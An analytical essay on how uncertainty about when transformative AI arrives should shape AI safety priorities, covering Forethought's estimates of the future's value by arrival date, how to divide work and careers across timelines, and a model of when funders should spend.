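| Chance of success | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
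|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
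| Product of the four rows | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Even a world that avoids all four failures might not reach a near-best future. Taylor and MacAskill had no strong view on how such a world's chance of reaching one varies with the arrival date, so they set it to 1 for every date. Only the ratios between dates are therefore meaningful.

MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because of the third row. He gives some weight to the idea that "good enough" is a narrow category that includes only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies. MacAskill and Taylor both still rank 2035 highest.

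By the published totals, the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 world as in the 2027 world on Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. A project that would cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore have to cut it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 world to have the same value on Taylor's estimates, or about 1.5 points on MacAskill's.

Both published totals for 2045 are wrong. Taylor's four factors multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which lowers the advantage of the 2035 world over the 2045 world from 1.93 to 1.75. MacAskill's factors multiply to 0.042, not 0.043, which raises the same ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. To be worth as much as work in the 2035 world, work in the 2045 world therefore has to cut takeover risk by 62–75% more, rather than the 58–93% given in the note. The correction brings the two estimates closer together but doesn't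 change the ranking or affect the choice between 2027 and 2035.

### How far the value of the future moves the answer

The 29% and 54% figures leave out how likely each date is. If arrival in 2035 were twice as likely as arrival in 2027, work in the 2027 world would need to cut the risk by 2.6 or 3.1 times as much as work in the 2035 world to have the same expected value.

These differences in value are also small next to the effect of neglectedness. If safety resources grow at 25% a year and returns are logarithmic, a unit of work cuts the risk about six times as much in 2027 as in 2035, so work aimed at 2027 breaks even with work aimed at 2035 if the probability of arrival in 2027 is 14%. Allowing for the difference in value raises that probability to 18% on Taylor's estimates and 21% on MacAskill's. With the other assumptions unchanged, resource growth of 3% a year would offset Taylor's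 29% difference, and 6% would offset MacAskill's 54%.

Even these adjustments may be too large, because they treat every future short of near-best as nearly worthless. Taylor and MacAskill concede that their simplifications are too strong. If any other future without AI takeover is worth three tenths as much as a near-best one, the 2035 world's advantage over the 2027 world shrinks to 10% on Taylor's figures and 5% on MacAskill's. If it is worth one tenth as much, the advantage is 20% and 16%. The advantage shrinks more on MacAskill's figures because he thinks near-best futures are so unlikely that these other futures make up most of the total expected value.

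### Another day's estimates

Taylor and MacAskill do not put much trust in the ranking. Before the exercise, they thought the future would probably be more valuable if AI came late, because early arrival seemed so chaotic. They hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely a Chinese lead becomes with time. They now warn that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on a different day, could easily rank the 2027 world first. They want readers to take from the note that the calculation should include the value of the future.

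The table supports the warning. The authors describe extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of the future if AI comes early, but in their figures it accounts for only a 5% difference between 2027 and 2035 for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill. The rows for good enough values and for reflection together account for 25% for Taylor and 47% for MacAskill. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure about reflection.

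If the 2035 world did no better than the 2027 world on those two rows, its advantage would fall to 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. Lowering both of Taylor's 2035 figures by eight percentage points, to 57% and 47%, would put the 2027 world ahead.

Part of this gap does reflect concentrated power. Both authors lowered their figures for good enough values to account for worlds ruled by, say, a hundred people, which is too many to count as extreme concentration. But they didn't publish the size of that adjustment. Their estimates also aren't independent, since they worked on the note together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of his arguments.

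### Will China lead if AI comes late?

One reader found it strange that the note expected America to lose its lead, and thought this major premise went almost unexplained. Forethought does offer some reasons. The United States controls the supply chain for advanced chips today, but China may eventually be able to make its own. A later surge in AI capabilities would also depend more on building chips in large numbers, and China may be better at rapid industrial expansion.

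Taylor builds this premise into the numbers through the chance that each country gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody else can resist it. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining one in the 2027 world, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. The figures for the United States are 85%, 55% and 35%. Taylor also assumes that a Chinese advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time, and that an American one would carry a coup risk of 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. These probabilities imply that China accounts for 5 of the 24 percentage points of extreme-concentration risk in 2027, about 15 of 20 in 2035 and nearly all of it in 2045.

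Some forecasters who expect AI much earlier accept the general direction. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* bases its argument for an American lead on computing power. The United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and the group expected little change through 2027. It didn't think Chinese talent would make up the difference, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But it agreed that China would be in a strong position if AI's rapid self-improvement didn't come until the 2030s.

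How strong China's chip industry becomes depends on American policy. The AI Futures Project thought that weak enforcement of export controls would let China make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and that strict enforcement could delay this until the late 2030s. Toby Ord suggests in *Broad Timelines* that by 2035 the controls may instead have helped China get ahead, by giving it a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. China may also have invaded Taiwan, where most of the West's advanced chips are made.

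Chip-making machines are the hardest part of the supply chain to copy. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that has developed commercial extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and have more than 100,000 components each. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history as a guide to when China will produce such machines on a commercial scale. Its starting point is the late 2030s, or the mid-2030s for an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light. These dates fit a large Chinese role in 2045 better than one in 2035, when China would probably still lack the best machines. They don't rule out a Chinese lead in 2035, since a country can also buy, smuggle or seize chips.

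The reader's objection has only a modest effect on the choice between 2027 and 2035. Assume that Taylor's other figures stay the same and that the total chance of either country gaining a decisive advantage in 2035 remains 85%. The 2035 future would then be worth 1.43 times as much as the 2027 one if strict controls held China's share to 10 points, and 1.17 times as much if China's share rose to 50 points. This calculation understates China's effect because it changes only the concentration row. With changes to that row alone, China's share would have to reach about 76 points to erase the 2035 future's advantage.

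The premise matters much more for the 2045 world. If China's chance stayed at 10% there too, and the 2045 world did as well as the 2035 world on values and reflection, the two futures would be worth about the same. In these figures, the future is worse if AI comes in 2045 only because of a greater Chinese role and a greater danger from AI-driven changes in people's values.

Whether anyone will gain a decisive advantage is also uncertain. Taylor puts the combined chance for the two countries at 95% in 2027 and 85% at the later dates, while MacAskill gives 90%, 75% and 60% for any country. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* tentatively concluded that the leading AI country could dominate the world economy, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology, and it was unclear whether it would. Military dominance might require less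 than that, but if technology spreads freely, the figures for both countries are too high.

The assumption about what China would do with such an advantage has the least support. Neither author derives the 50% chance of extreme concentration, and lowering it to 30% could halve the difference between the two countries. MacAskill also mentioned a reason to favour a Chinese lead. If AI floods the world with harmful but persuasive ideas, a state that controls information might protect people from them better than an open society could. On balance, he still thought good ideas were more likely to win in an open society.

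### Which dates suit which work?

Forethought concludes that leverage for preventing AI takeover is probably highest if AI arrives between 2028 and 2036, which is 2 to 10 years after the note's publication. People who can start work immediately have the most leverage if AI arrives near the beginning of that range, and funders have the most if it arrives near the end. For improving the future in other ways, Forethought thinks leverage is highest if AI arrives more than 10 years after publication.

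Taylor and MacAskill estimate the value of the future at each date but not how much risk anyone could remove, so the conclusion about takeover rests on their judgement. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could cut the risk by 30–50% more if AI came in 2027. The growth calculation above makes this more than plausible for work that is equally useful at both dates, because safety resources only have to grow by a few per cent a year. It might not be true of a project that is too slow to help by the end of 2027.

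The case for aiming trajectory work at late arrival is simpler. Improvements to the future count only if AI doesn't take over, and Taylor and MacAskill expect takeover to be less likely the later AI comes. They couldn't tell whether late arrival would make such improvements easier or harder. Later workers would understand the problems better, because in-depth analysis of some, including AI-enabled coups and the gradual loss of human influence, began only in the last few years. But people in AI safety would have weaker ties to the leading AI projects, so they would probably find it harder to get those projects to consider unusual concerns such as the welfare of AI systems.

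The note gives no figures for this comparison, but Metaculus forecasts of existential risk from AGI can be used instead. If all of that risk came from takeover, the chance of avoiding takeover would be 50% if AGI arrived in 2025–29, 72% in the 2030s and 84% in 2040–59. The same improvement to the future would then be worth 1.4 times as much if AGI arrived in the 2030s as in 2025–29, and 1.7 times as much if it arrived in 2040–59. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 10% or less in every period would find hardly any difference. The argument for focusing on late arrival is therefore strongest for people who think early AI is very dangerous.

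It also doesn't cover every kind of trajectory work. The note counts preventing AI-enabled coups as work on the quality of the future, yet by Taylor's inputs, an American coup is far more likely if AI comes early. Such a coup accounts for 19 percentage points of extreme-concentration risk if AI arrives in 2027, 5.5 if it arrives in 2035 and 2.5 if it arrives in 2045. Suppose a project could remove a tenth of the coup risk at any of these dates. With Taylor's other factors and the Metaculus survival rates, it would be worth about twice as much in the 2027 world as in the 2035 world, and six times as much as in the 2045 world. Someone working to prevent coups would have good reason to ignore the advice to focus on AI arriving more than 10 years from now.

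Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks most people in the field should focus on early AI, considers this part of the argument the best reason to disagree with him. If much of the field's effort should go into improving the future, and that work has more leverage when AI comes late, fewer people should prepare for early arrival. In his reply to *Broad Timelines*, he rejected both claims but said he was very uncertain about them.

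Another commenter there complained that research on problems other than takeover tends to assume there is plenty of time. The commenter had seen almost no research reports that explained how to solve these problems if AI came soon. The commenter thought the best answer in that case was to pause AI development, and that the field should put more of its effort into delaying AI.

By Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates, the future is worth 29% or 54% more if AI comes in 2035 instead of 2027. These figures may not apply to a delay imposed by governments. If AI arrives late without anyone's intervention, that is a sign that it is hard to improve, which is one reason to expect slower progress after automation. A pause would give people the extra years to prepare without making AI any harder to improve, so progress might still be very fast once the pause ended. The benefit would depend on what people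 did with the time and on whether China paused too.

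## How should work be divided when it can help in more than one world?

An impact multiplier applies to the next unit of work, and it falls as more people act on it because returns diminish. Someone planning for the whole field should therefore move people into early-world work only until one more unit of it has the same expected value (probability × marginal impact) as one more unit of late-world work. The exception is that a world should get no work if its first unit would have a lower expected value than the other world's last.

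### Early deadlines first

Giving each world effort in proportion to its probability requires dividing the early work unevenly, because work on the later world can continue after the earlier date has passed. In an example from 2023, a planner has 500 people, nobody else will ever work on AI safety, and AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. If the planner splits the 500 evenly for the first ten years, the 2033 world gets 2,500 person-years of work. The 2043 world gets the other 2,500, plus 5,000 more after 2033, when everyone works on it. To give each world 5,000, the planner has to put all 500 people on the 2033 problem for the first ten years.

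The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, that each unit of work helps in only one world, and that nobody has worked on the problem before. Count all the work done before the early deadline as 1. If AI hasn't arrived by then, people will do a further G units, all for the late world. If a share s of present work goes to the early world, the early world gets s in total and the late world gets (1 − s) + G. One more unit of work is then worth p/s in the early world and (1 − p)/(1 − s + G) in the late one. These are equal when

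s = p(1 + G),

and if the formula gives more than 100%, all present work should go to the early world.

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving at the end of 2030, four years from now, and otherwise arrives twelve years later. A field of constant size would do three times as much work in those twelve years as in the first four, so G is 3 and the early world should get 80% of present work. The table shows how the advantage of early-world work shrinks as its share rises to 80%.

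| Share of present work aimed at 2030 | Value of one more early-world unit | Value of one more late-world unit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.21 | 9.8 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

Two people with the same forecasts could therefore give opposite advice if one thought a tenth of the field was preparing for early arrival and the other thought nearly all of it was.

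Growth in the field raises the share of work that should go to the early world. If the field's work grows by 10% a year, G is 6.7 and everyone should work on the 2030 deadline until it passes. Nearsightedness has a similar effect. If work done now for the late world is only half as useful as work done closer to the time, later work matters more to the late world, and G in effect doubles.

Past work can matter just as much. Under the same assumptions, the early world should get a fraction p of all work done by the late deadline, including past work. Suppose the field has already done as much work as it will do in the next four years. The total by the late deadline is then 5 units, and the early world should get 1 of them. If half the past work was for the early world, only 50% of present work should go to it, and if all the past work was for the early world, no present work should.

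Nobody has counted how the field's effort is divided. Ord suspects that it leans too far towards early arrival but admits that the full range of work is hard to see. Delaney suggested that someone measure the division, and a reader of the essay proposed a table with kinds of work down the side, arrival dates across the top and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Comparing the table with where people work would show which high-leverage cells have few people working on them.

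In a comment on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), by Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, a reader gave the hypothetical example of equal odds on arrival within ten years, on medium timelines and on long ones. The reader suggested that the best division of people might then be something like 70%, 15% and 15%. The formula gives 70% for arrival within ten years if later work totals 1.1 times the work of the first ten years, which a field of constant size would do in another eleven years. But the reader believed the field was growing by at least 40% a year. If that growth lasted, the formula would assign everyone to prepare for arrival within ten years.

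Lawsen doubted that it is sensible to allocate talent by first deciding what fraction of a community should do what. The formula is also too simple to serve as a quota, because it assumes that late-world work can always wait until the early deadline has passed and that early-world work is useless afterwards.

### Transfer

Most projects would do some good whenever AI arrived. Transfer is the share of a project's value that survives if AI arrives at a different date from the one the project was aimed at. Suppose that project A, aimed at early arrival, is worth 10 if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late, and that project B, aimed at late arrival, is worth 2 and 9. A's transfer is 40% and B's is 22%. Their expected values are

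A: 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

B: 2p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 7p,

so A is better when the probability of early arrival is above 38%. If A were worth nothing in the late world, it would need a probability above 53%.

Transfer can also be negative. A campaign that convinces the public that AI will arrive by 2030 may leave its organisers discredited in 2035 if AI has not arrived. A would need a 58% probability of early arrival if it did 2 units of harm in the late world.

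A third project that is fairly good in both worlds might be better than either A or B. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to favour investments that are valuable across scenarios, and singles out evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research. Whether that is good advice depends on how much value is lost by compromising. A project worth 7 in both worlds is better than either A or B when the probability of early arrival is between 29% and 50%. It is also better than dividing effort equally between A and B, which would yield 6 in the early world and 6.5 in the late one. A project worth 6 in both worlds would never be the best choice, because A is worth more than 6 whenever the probability is above 33%, and B is worth more than 6 whenever it is below 43%.

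### What can wait?

If AI comes late, there may be time for both projects, and the planner only has to decide which to do first. Suppose that B keeps 80% of its late-world value if it starts after A, and that A keeps all of its late-world value if it starts after B. Doing A first gains 8 units in the early world, where A is worth 10 and B is worth 2. It loses 1.8 units in the late world, because the delay removes a fifth of B's value. A should go first when 8p is greater than 1.8(1 − p), or when the probability of early arrival is above about 18%.

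That is less than half the 38% that A needs when the field can do only one project. The figure is lower because people who prepare for 2030 can turn to the longer projects if AI hasn't arrived by then, while people who prepare for 2040 can't go back if AI arrives in 2030. Delaney counts this option value as a reason to act on early arrival, but notes that some long projects, such as building a community, need years of continuous work and can't be left until the end.

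The order therefore depends heavily on how much of B's value survives a delay. A would need a probability above 36% to go first if B kept half its value, and above 53% if B kept none.

An institution that needs eight years to become useful will be ready for AI that arrives in 2035 or later if it starts in January 2027, and for AI that arrives in 2039 or later if it starts in January 2031. If the late world's arrival dates are spread evenly over 2031–2050, the four-year delay reduces the years in which the institution would help from 16 to 12, so it keeps 75% of its value. If the dates are spread evenly over 2031–2040, the number of useful years falls from six to two, and the institution keeps only a third of its value. Someone who expects late-world AI to arrive by 2040 therefore has much more reason to start slow projects now than someone who spreads the dates out to 2050.

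AI developers have a particular reason to prepare for early arrival first, because they may have to use their safety methods at short notice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, treats a wide range of arrival dates as plausible, including dates before 2030, and concludes that frontier developers need an "anytime" approach, one they could put in place if AI came early. This means that some usable plan should exist at all times, but not all research has to apply to current systems.

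### Ord and Greenblatt on slow projects

Ord and Greenblatt agree that the arrival date is very uncertain and that preparing for early arrival has special advantages, but they disagree about what most people in AI safety should do.

Ord thinks the field probably undervalues projects that need five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD or climbing the ranks of a government. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be best about half the time after considering them. His reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

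Ord's examples include the donation pledge organisation Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and after 17 years more than 10,000 people had joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples show that slow projects can have very large benefits, but Ord chose them because they succeeded. A planner also needs to know how often such projects fail, and how much the successful ones had achieved after three or four years.

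Greenblatt argues for putting most of the field's talent into early arrival, partly because he expects work aimed at early arrival to transfer better to late arrival than the reverse. He adds that early-arrival work generally does little harm if AI comes late. He also thinks a near deadline makes people think more concretely and avoid some biases.

Good examples support Greenblatt's side. Methods for supervising AI systems, research into how they work internally, and domestic regulation could all matter in 2028 and still matter in 2040, while a political career that starts in local government would achieve very little by 2028. But Ord's description of a late world suggests that work tied to present conditions will transfer less. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, didn't exist nine years before his essay. By 2035 the leading companies may be different too, and a safety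 method built around one company's current models may not apply to any models still in use.

Greenblatt's position depends on how much of project A's value carries over to the late world. If the field can do only one of projects A and B, and early arrival has a 20% probability, A has to keep 70% of its value in the late world to tie with B. That falls to 63% if the probability is 25%, and to 10% if it is 50%. Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance within five years and Greenblatt gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance, so part of their disagreement about projects comes from their forecasts, even allowing for the different thresholds.

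The rest is partly about which projects can wait. With time for both projects, A needed only an 18% probability to go first, and even Ord's forecast meets that threshold. But most of the projects Ord defends lose a lot from delay. For example, an organisation founded in 2031 has four fewer years to grow by 2038 than one founded in 2027. Greenblatt's argument is therefore strongest against late-world research that someone could do equally well later, and weakest against late-world institutions.

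Their recommendations also overlap more than they seem. A field that puts 70% of its people on early arrival and 30% on slow projects follows both "Most people should focus on early arrival" and "the portfolio should include some slow projects". In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends that individuals specialise while the field covers every plausible date. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or gain real influence over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

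### Handing unfinished research to AI

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that some long-term research might be useful even if AI arrives long before anyone finishes it. Once AI systems can do research, people will have to tell them what to work on, and people can give clearer directions on subjects that humans have already partly worked out. Without that unfinished work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. Nesov thinks this matters most for theoretical subjects such as decision theory, which would have no practical use for decades if only humans worked on them.

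If Nesov is right, late-world research helps more in the early world than it seems to. Suppose the prospect of AI assistance raised B's early-world value from 2 to 5. If the field could do only one project, A would be the better choice only if the probability of early arrival were above 50%, instead of above 38%.

One reader objected that somebody has to choose to pursue the research. If a few companies control the AI researchers, those companies may never assign any of them to a subject their leaders don't respect, so people who want their unfinished work continued should spend time making it credible. Another reader replied that outsiders could use the models that companies sell to the public. That would work only if companies kept selling their best models, and others thought they might stop, either because the models were too useful to criminals or because the companies could gain more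 by using them in-house. The companies also have far more computing power than outside researchers.

Another objection was that deep theory takes time away from testing existing systems and from policy work. One reader guessed that early arrival cuts the usefulness of long-term research by a factor of ten. B is worth 9 in the late world, so by that guess it would be worth 0.9 in the early world, and A's threshold would fall to 35%. The same reader worried that a mistaken theory could mislead the AI systems that inherited it. Others pointed out that the plan relies on trusting AI with safety research before anyone has made AI safe.

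The hand-off argument also affects which parts of a long project should come first. Engineering-heavy work can wait until AI makes engineering easy. Developing ways to check whether an approach works is more urgent, because without them nobody could tell whether the AI had finished the research properly.

This claim is weaker than saying that all safety research should wait for better-informed researchers. *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* criticizes the argument that the field should move resources away from present research because researchers close to the end will know more about how AI works. Nesov's proposal requires research now so that there is something to hand over.

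### Kidd's exercise

A field can assign people to prepare for different AI arrival dates, but a person choosing between a job and a degree usually has to plan around one. Ryan Kidd devised an exercise for this choice in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AI timelines*. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.) Kidd had seen many newcomers drop everything to work on projects that would pay off only if AI came soon, though they often lacked the research experience to contribute much.

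In this exercise, you write down your probabilities that AI arrives in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each year, you write the plan you would follow if you were certain AI would arrive then, and estimate how much that plan would lower the risk of catastrophe. You then multiply each year's probability by its plan's reduction in risk, and follow the plan with the highest result.

Taken literally, this leaves out transfer, because it counts each plan only in the year it was made for. For projects A and B, that means comparing 10p with 9(1 − p), so A comes out ahead only when p is above 47%, whereas in the full calculation it does so above 38%. The "~" in Kidd's title allows for some of this. Kidd suggests combining parts of the plans, especially for people who dislike the risk of achieving nothing, and notes that some early-arrival research is also good preparation for later work.

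One reader, who thought AI would probably arrive within five years, objected that the dates would mislead people and suggested 2024, 2026 and 2028 instead. Kidd answered that the dates were defaults that anyone could change. The defaults need changing now because the first is next year.

A deeper objection was that none of the three plans will include seeking evidence about when AI will arrive, because someone certain of the date has no reason to. But a person who is unsure should value a first year in which they find out whether they are good at research, or whether AI is progressing faster than they thought. Another reader proposed comparing staged plans instead, such as one plan for the years to 2027 and a different one to follow if AI hasn't arrived by then. That would account for which work can wait as well as what the person might learn.

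Several readers thought newcomers underestimated how much they could contribute soon. Some people had made useful contributions within their first year, and routes other than research, such as policy and outreach, might be even quicker. Readers also asked for estimates of how the field would grow. One researcher adds more in a field of 300 than in a field of 1,500, and five times as much under logarithmic returns if those numbers reflect the total work done.

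Kidd also asked what would happen if everyone followed the exercise. People with the same forecasts and abilities would all choose the same date, and work aimed at that date would then have less expected value than work aimed at the others. The exercise therefore requires up-to-date estimates of marginal impact that include what everyone else is doing. The result can also be too close to act on. One reader imagined someone who would have eight times the impact if AI came late but thought early arrival seven times as likely. The late plan would have 14% more expected value, a difference much smaller than the likely error in either number.

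### Different people, same forecast

Suppose a student and an experienced researcher both give AI a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, 40% in 2033 and 30% in 2045. They also agree that a standard unit of safety work would have an impact of 4 if AI arrives in 2028, 2 if it arrives in 2033 and 1 if it arrives in 2045. They differ only in how many units they could contribute by each date.

| Arrival | Probability | Impact of a standard unit | Student's units | Student's expected impact | Researcher's units | Researcher's expected impact |
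|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 10 | 12.0 |
| 2033 | 40% | 2 | 5 | 4.0 | 12 | 9.6 |
| 2045 | 30% | 1 | 8 | 2.4 | 12 | 3.6 |

The student should prepare for 2033 and the researcher for 2028. This division would hold even if 2028 became much more or less neglected. As more people prepared for 2028, the impact of a standard unit there would fall, but the researcher would switch to 2033 only if it fell below 3.2. The student would switch to 2028 only if it rose above 13.3. Between those values, a well-organised field would have experienced people prepare for 2028 and students for 2033.

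Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described the same trade-off in a May 2026 interview with the organization. He said that someone who had spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, but that AI safety becomes less neglected each year. He concluded that the best year to aim for is when the rising curve of ability crosses the falling curve of leverage. For most young people, he said, that is somewhat later than the earliest plausible arrival of AI.

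Before allowing for probability, the best year is the one where the person's ability stops growing by a higher percentage than the field's total resources. The point where the two curves cross has no special meaning, since they are in different units. Todd's range runs from becoming 10 times as useful in ten years, which requires growth of 26% a year, to becoming 100 times as useful, which requires 58%. If safety resources grow by 25% a year and returns are logarithmic, the value of a unit of work falls by a factor of 9.3 over the decade. The tenfold improvement would barely make up for that, while the hundredfold improvement would give the official 11 times the graduate's impact.

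Todd also argued, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, that some training is worthwhile even for people who expect only five more years of useful work. He said that a year of training that raises someone's productivity by 20% makes up for the time spent in four or five years. It takes slightly longer if the person produces nothing else during that year, because four years at 1.2 times normal output come to 4.8 years' worth of work, rather than the five they would otherwise have done. The training would have to add 25% to break even over five years, and more if earlier years count for more. Todd thinks many people could gain much more than 20%, for instance by retraining in machine learning.

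A PhD is a harder case because it takes so long. Lawsen calculated the expected value lost to this delay from a Metaculus forecast in early 2023, which gave a 41% chance that AI would arrive more than six years later and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Leaving out the 9%, a person who delayed their career by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its expected value, so the delay would have to make them a little more than twice as effective to compensate. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 37% chance of arrival after January 2033, so a six-year delay starting now would have to make them 2.7 times as effective.

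Lawsen thought this overstated the downside of a PhD, since PhD students do research and some had already produced valuable safety work. He concluded that a person's fit with a particular PhD mattered more than the forecast. The reader who suggested the 70–15–15 split thought Lawsen had understated the urgency, because a year's work is worth more while the field is small and because some research has to happen in sequence. Lawsen replied that people working just before AI arrives will have a clearer picture of what that AI will be like, which helps their work, and that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one.

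Some of the advice about PhDs conflicts because it is about different jobs. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* warns that a PhD commits a student for three to seven years, and recommends direct work to people who mainly want skills or credibility. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave agrees that a PhD isn't the best preparation for most roles, but recommends it for people who want to lead their own research direction and supervise others. That preparation is worth more the longer the field has to benefit from its research leaders.

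Fear of regret can also distort these choices. Ord observes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that people dread spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete. They might feel foolish afterwards, but the project could still have been the right choice given what they knew.

Money is easy to divide, so funders can apply the equal-marginal-value rule grant by grant and don't have to commit everything to one date. But money helps only if someone can use it in time. Suppose a funder has $1 billion, early-world projects can make good use of $300 million before AI arrives, and a dollar spent on them has four times the expected value of a dollar spent on late-world projects. The funder should give $300 million to the early-world projects and the other $700 million to late-world projects. An experienced researcher with the same forecasts could reasonably spend all their time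 on the early world. Forethought's estimates also favor earlier dates for experienced people than for funders.

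## When should a funder spend if the arrival date is unknown?

A funder who sets aside $700 million for late-world projects doesn't have to spend it all at once. Invested money grows, and in a few years the funder may know more about when AI will arrive and what would make it safe. But money still invested when AI arrives may have done nothing to help. The timeline distribution therefore affects both how fast to spend and what to spend on.

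In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) mathematically model a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. They look for the schedule of yearly spending that gives the best chance that AI goes well.

### From money to a chance of success

A simplified version of the model has three equations:

M′(t) = r × M(t) − x(t)

R′(t) = x(t)^η

U = ∫ p(t) × 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (R(t) − R₀))) dt

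In the first equation, M(t) is the money the funder has at time t, and M′(t) is how fast it changes. The money grows at rate r and shrinks by x(t), the amount the funder spends per year.

The second equation relates spending to research. R(t) is the stock of research, and η (eta) sets how much more research a bigger yearly budget buys. Cook and Corlouer use η = 0.3, so doubling a year's budget buys only 23% more research. A funder who spends $100 million in each of two years gets 62% more research than one who spends $200 million in a single year. In Cotton-Barratt's model, returns diminish only with total spending. Here they diminish with each year's spending, so the funder has a reason to spread spending out even if the arrival date is certain.

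The third equation defines the funder's goal, U, which is the overall chance of success. The fraction is an S-curve that turns research into a chance of success. R₀ is the amount of research that gives a 50% chance, and l is how steeply the chance rises around that point. p(t) is the timeline distribution, as before, and ∫ means "add up over all dates from now on".

Research funded in 2027 still helps if AI arrives in 2040, while a dollar saved in 2027 doesn't help if AI arrives before the funder spends it. But the saved dollar may have grown to four by 2040. The best spending schedule balances the benefit of funding research early against the growth of savings.

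The full model adds influence, meaning the field's control over how AI is developed, whether through personal contacts or through laws. Research and influence together make up preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

I is the stock of influence, and γ is the weight on research (unrelated to the earlier γ, which measured diminishing returns). The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and when ρ is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits preparedness. The S-curve then uses S in place of R.

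The full version also multiplies each date's contribution by a discount factor, e^(−dt), to account for the risk that another catastrophe makes the work useless first. If d is 2% a year, success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022. One reader thought 2% was far too high for risks other than AI. A lower rate would favour slower spending.

### What the 2022 inputs gave

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. If AI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium and 4% in the hard. The table gives the best average annual spending for 2022–2030 as an approximate share of the funder's capital.

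| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

They estimated actual spending at no more than 3% a year. They also modeled a funder who spends 4% a year indefinitely. Compared with that policy, the best path at medium difficulty raised the chance of success by a relative 39% for a median arrival date of 2030 and 15% for 2040. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the relative increase was less than 2%, so a funder with that view would lose almost nothing by ignoring the model.

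Difficulty has opposite effects in the top and bottom rows, probably because of the S-curve. If the problem is hard and AI is close, only very fast spending can reach the steep part of the curve. If AI is decades away, the funder can reach it later with more money.

High spending also doesn't necessarily shrink the fund. The model assumes that capital initially grows at 20% a year, with growth falling towards 8.5% over about a decade, so a fund that spends 12% a year still grows at first.

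The table's results are for 2022, so they don't directly apply today. A 2030 median was eight years away then and is about four years away now. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 therefore leaves less time than any row of the table covers, while Ord's median of 2038 falls between the first two rows.

The wealth figures are even more out of date. The model starts with $4 billion for AI safety, based on an estimate that donors in the effective altruism community held $32.3 billion. More than half of that, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month.

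The expected wealth has since grown greatly. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, discussed an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The estimate covers all causes and depends on OpenAI and Anthropic going public as planned.

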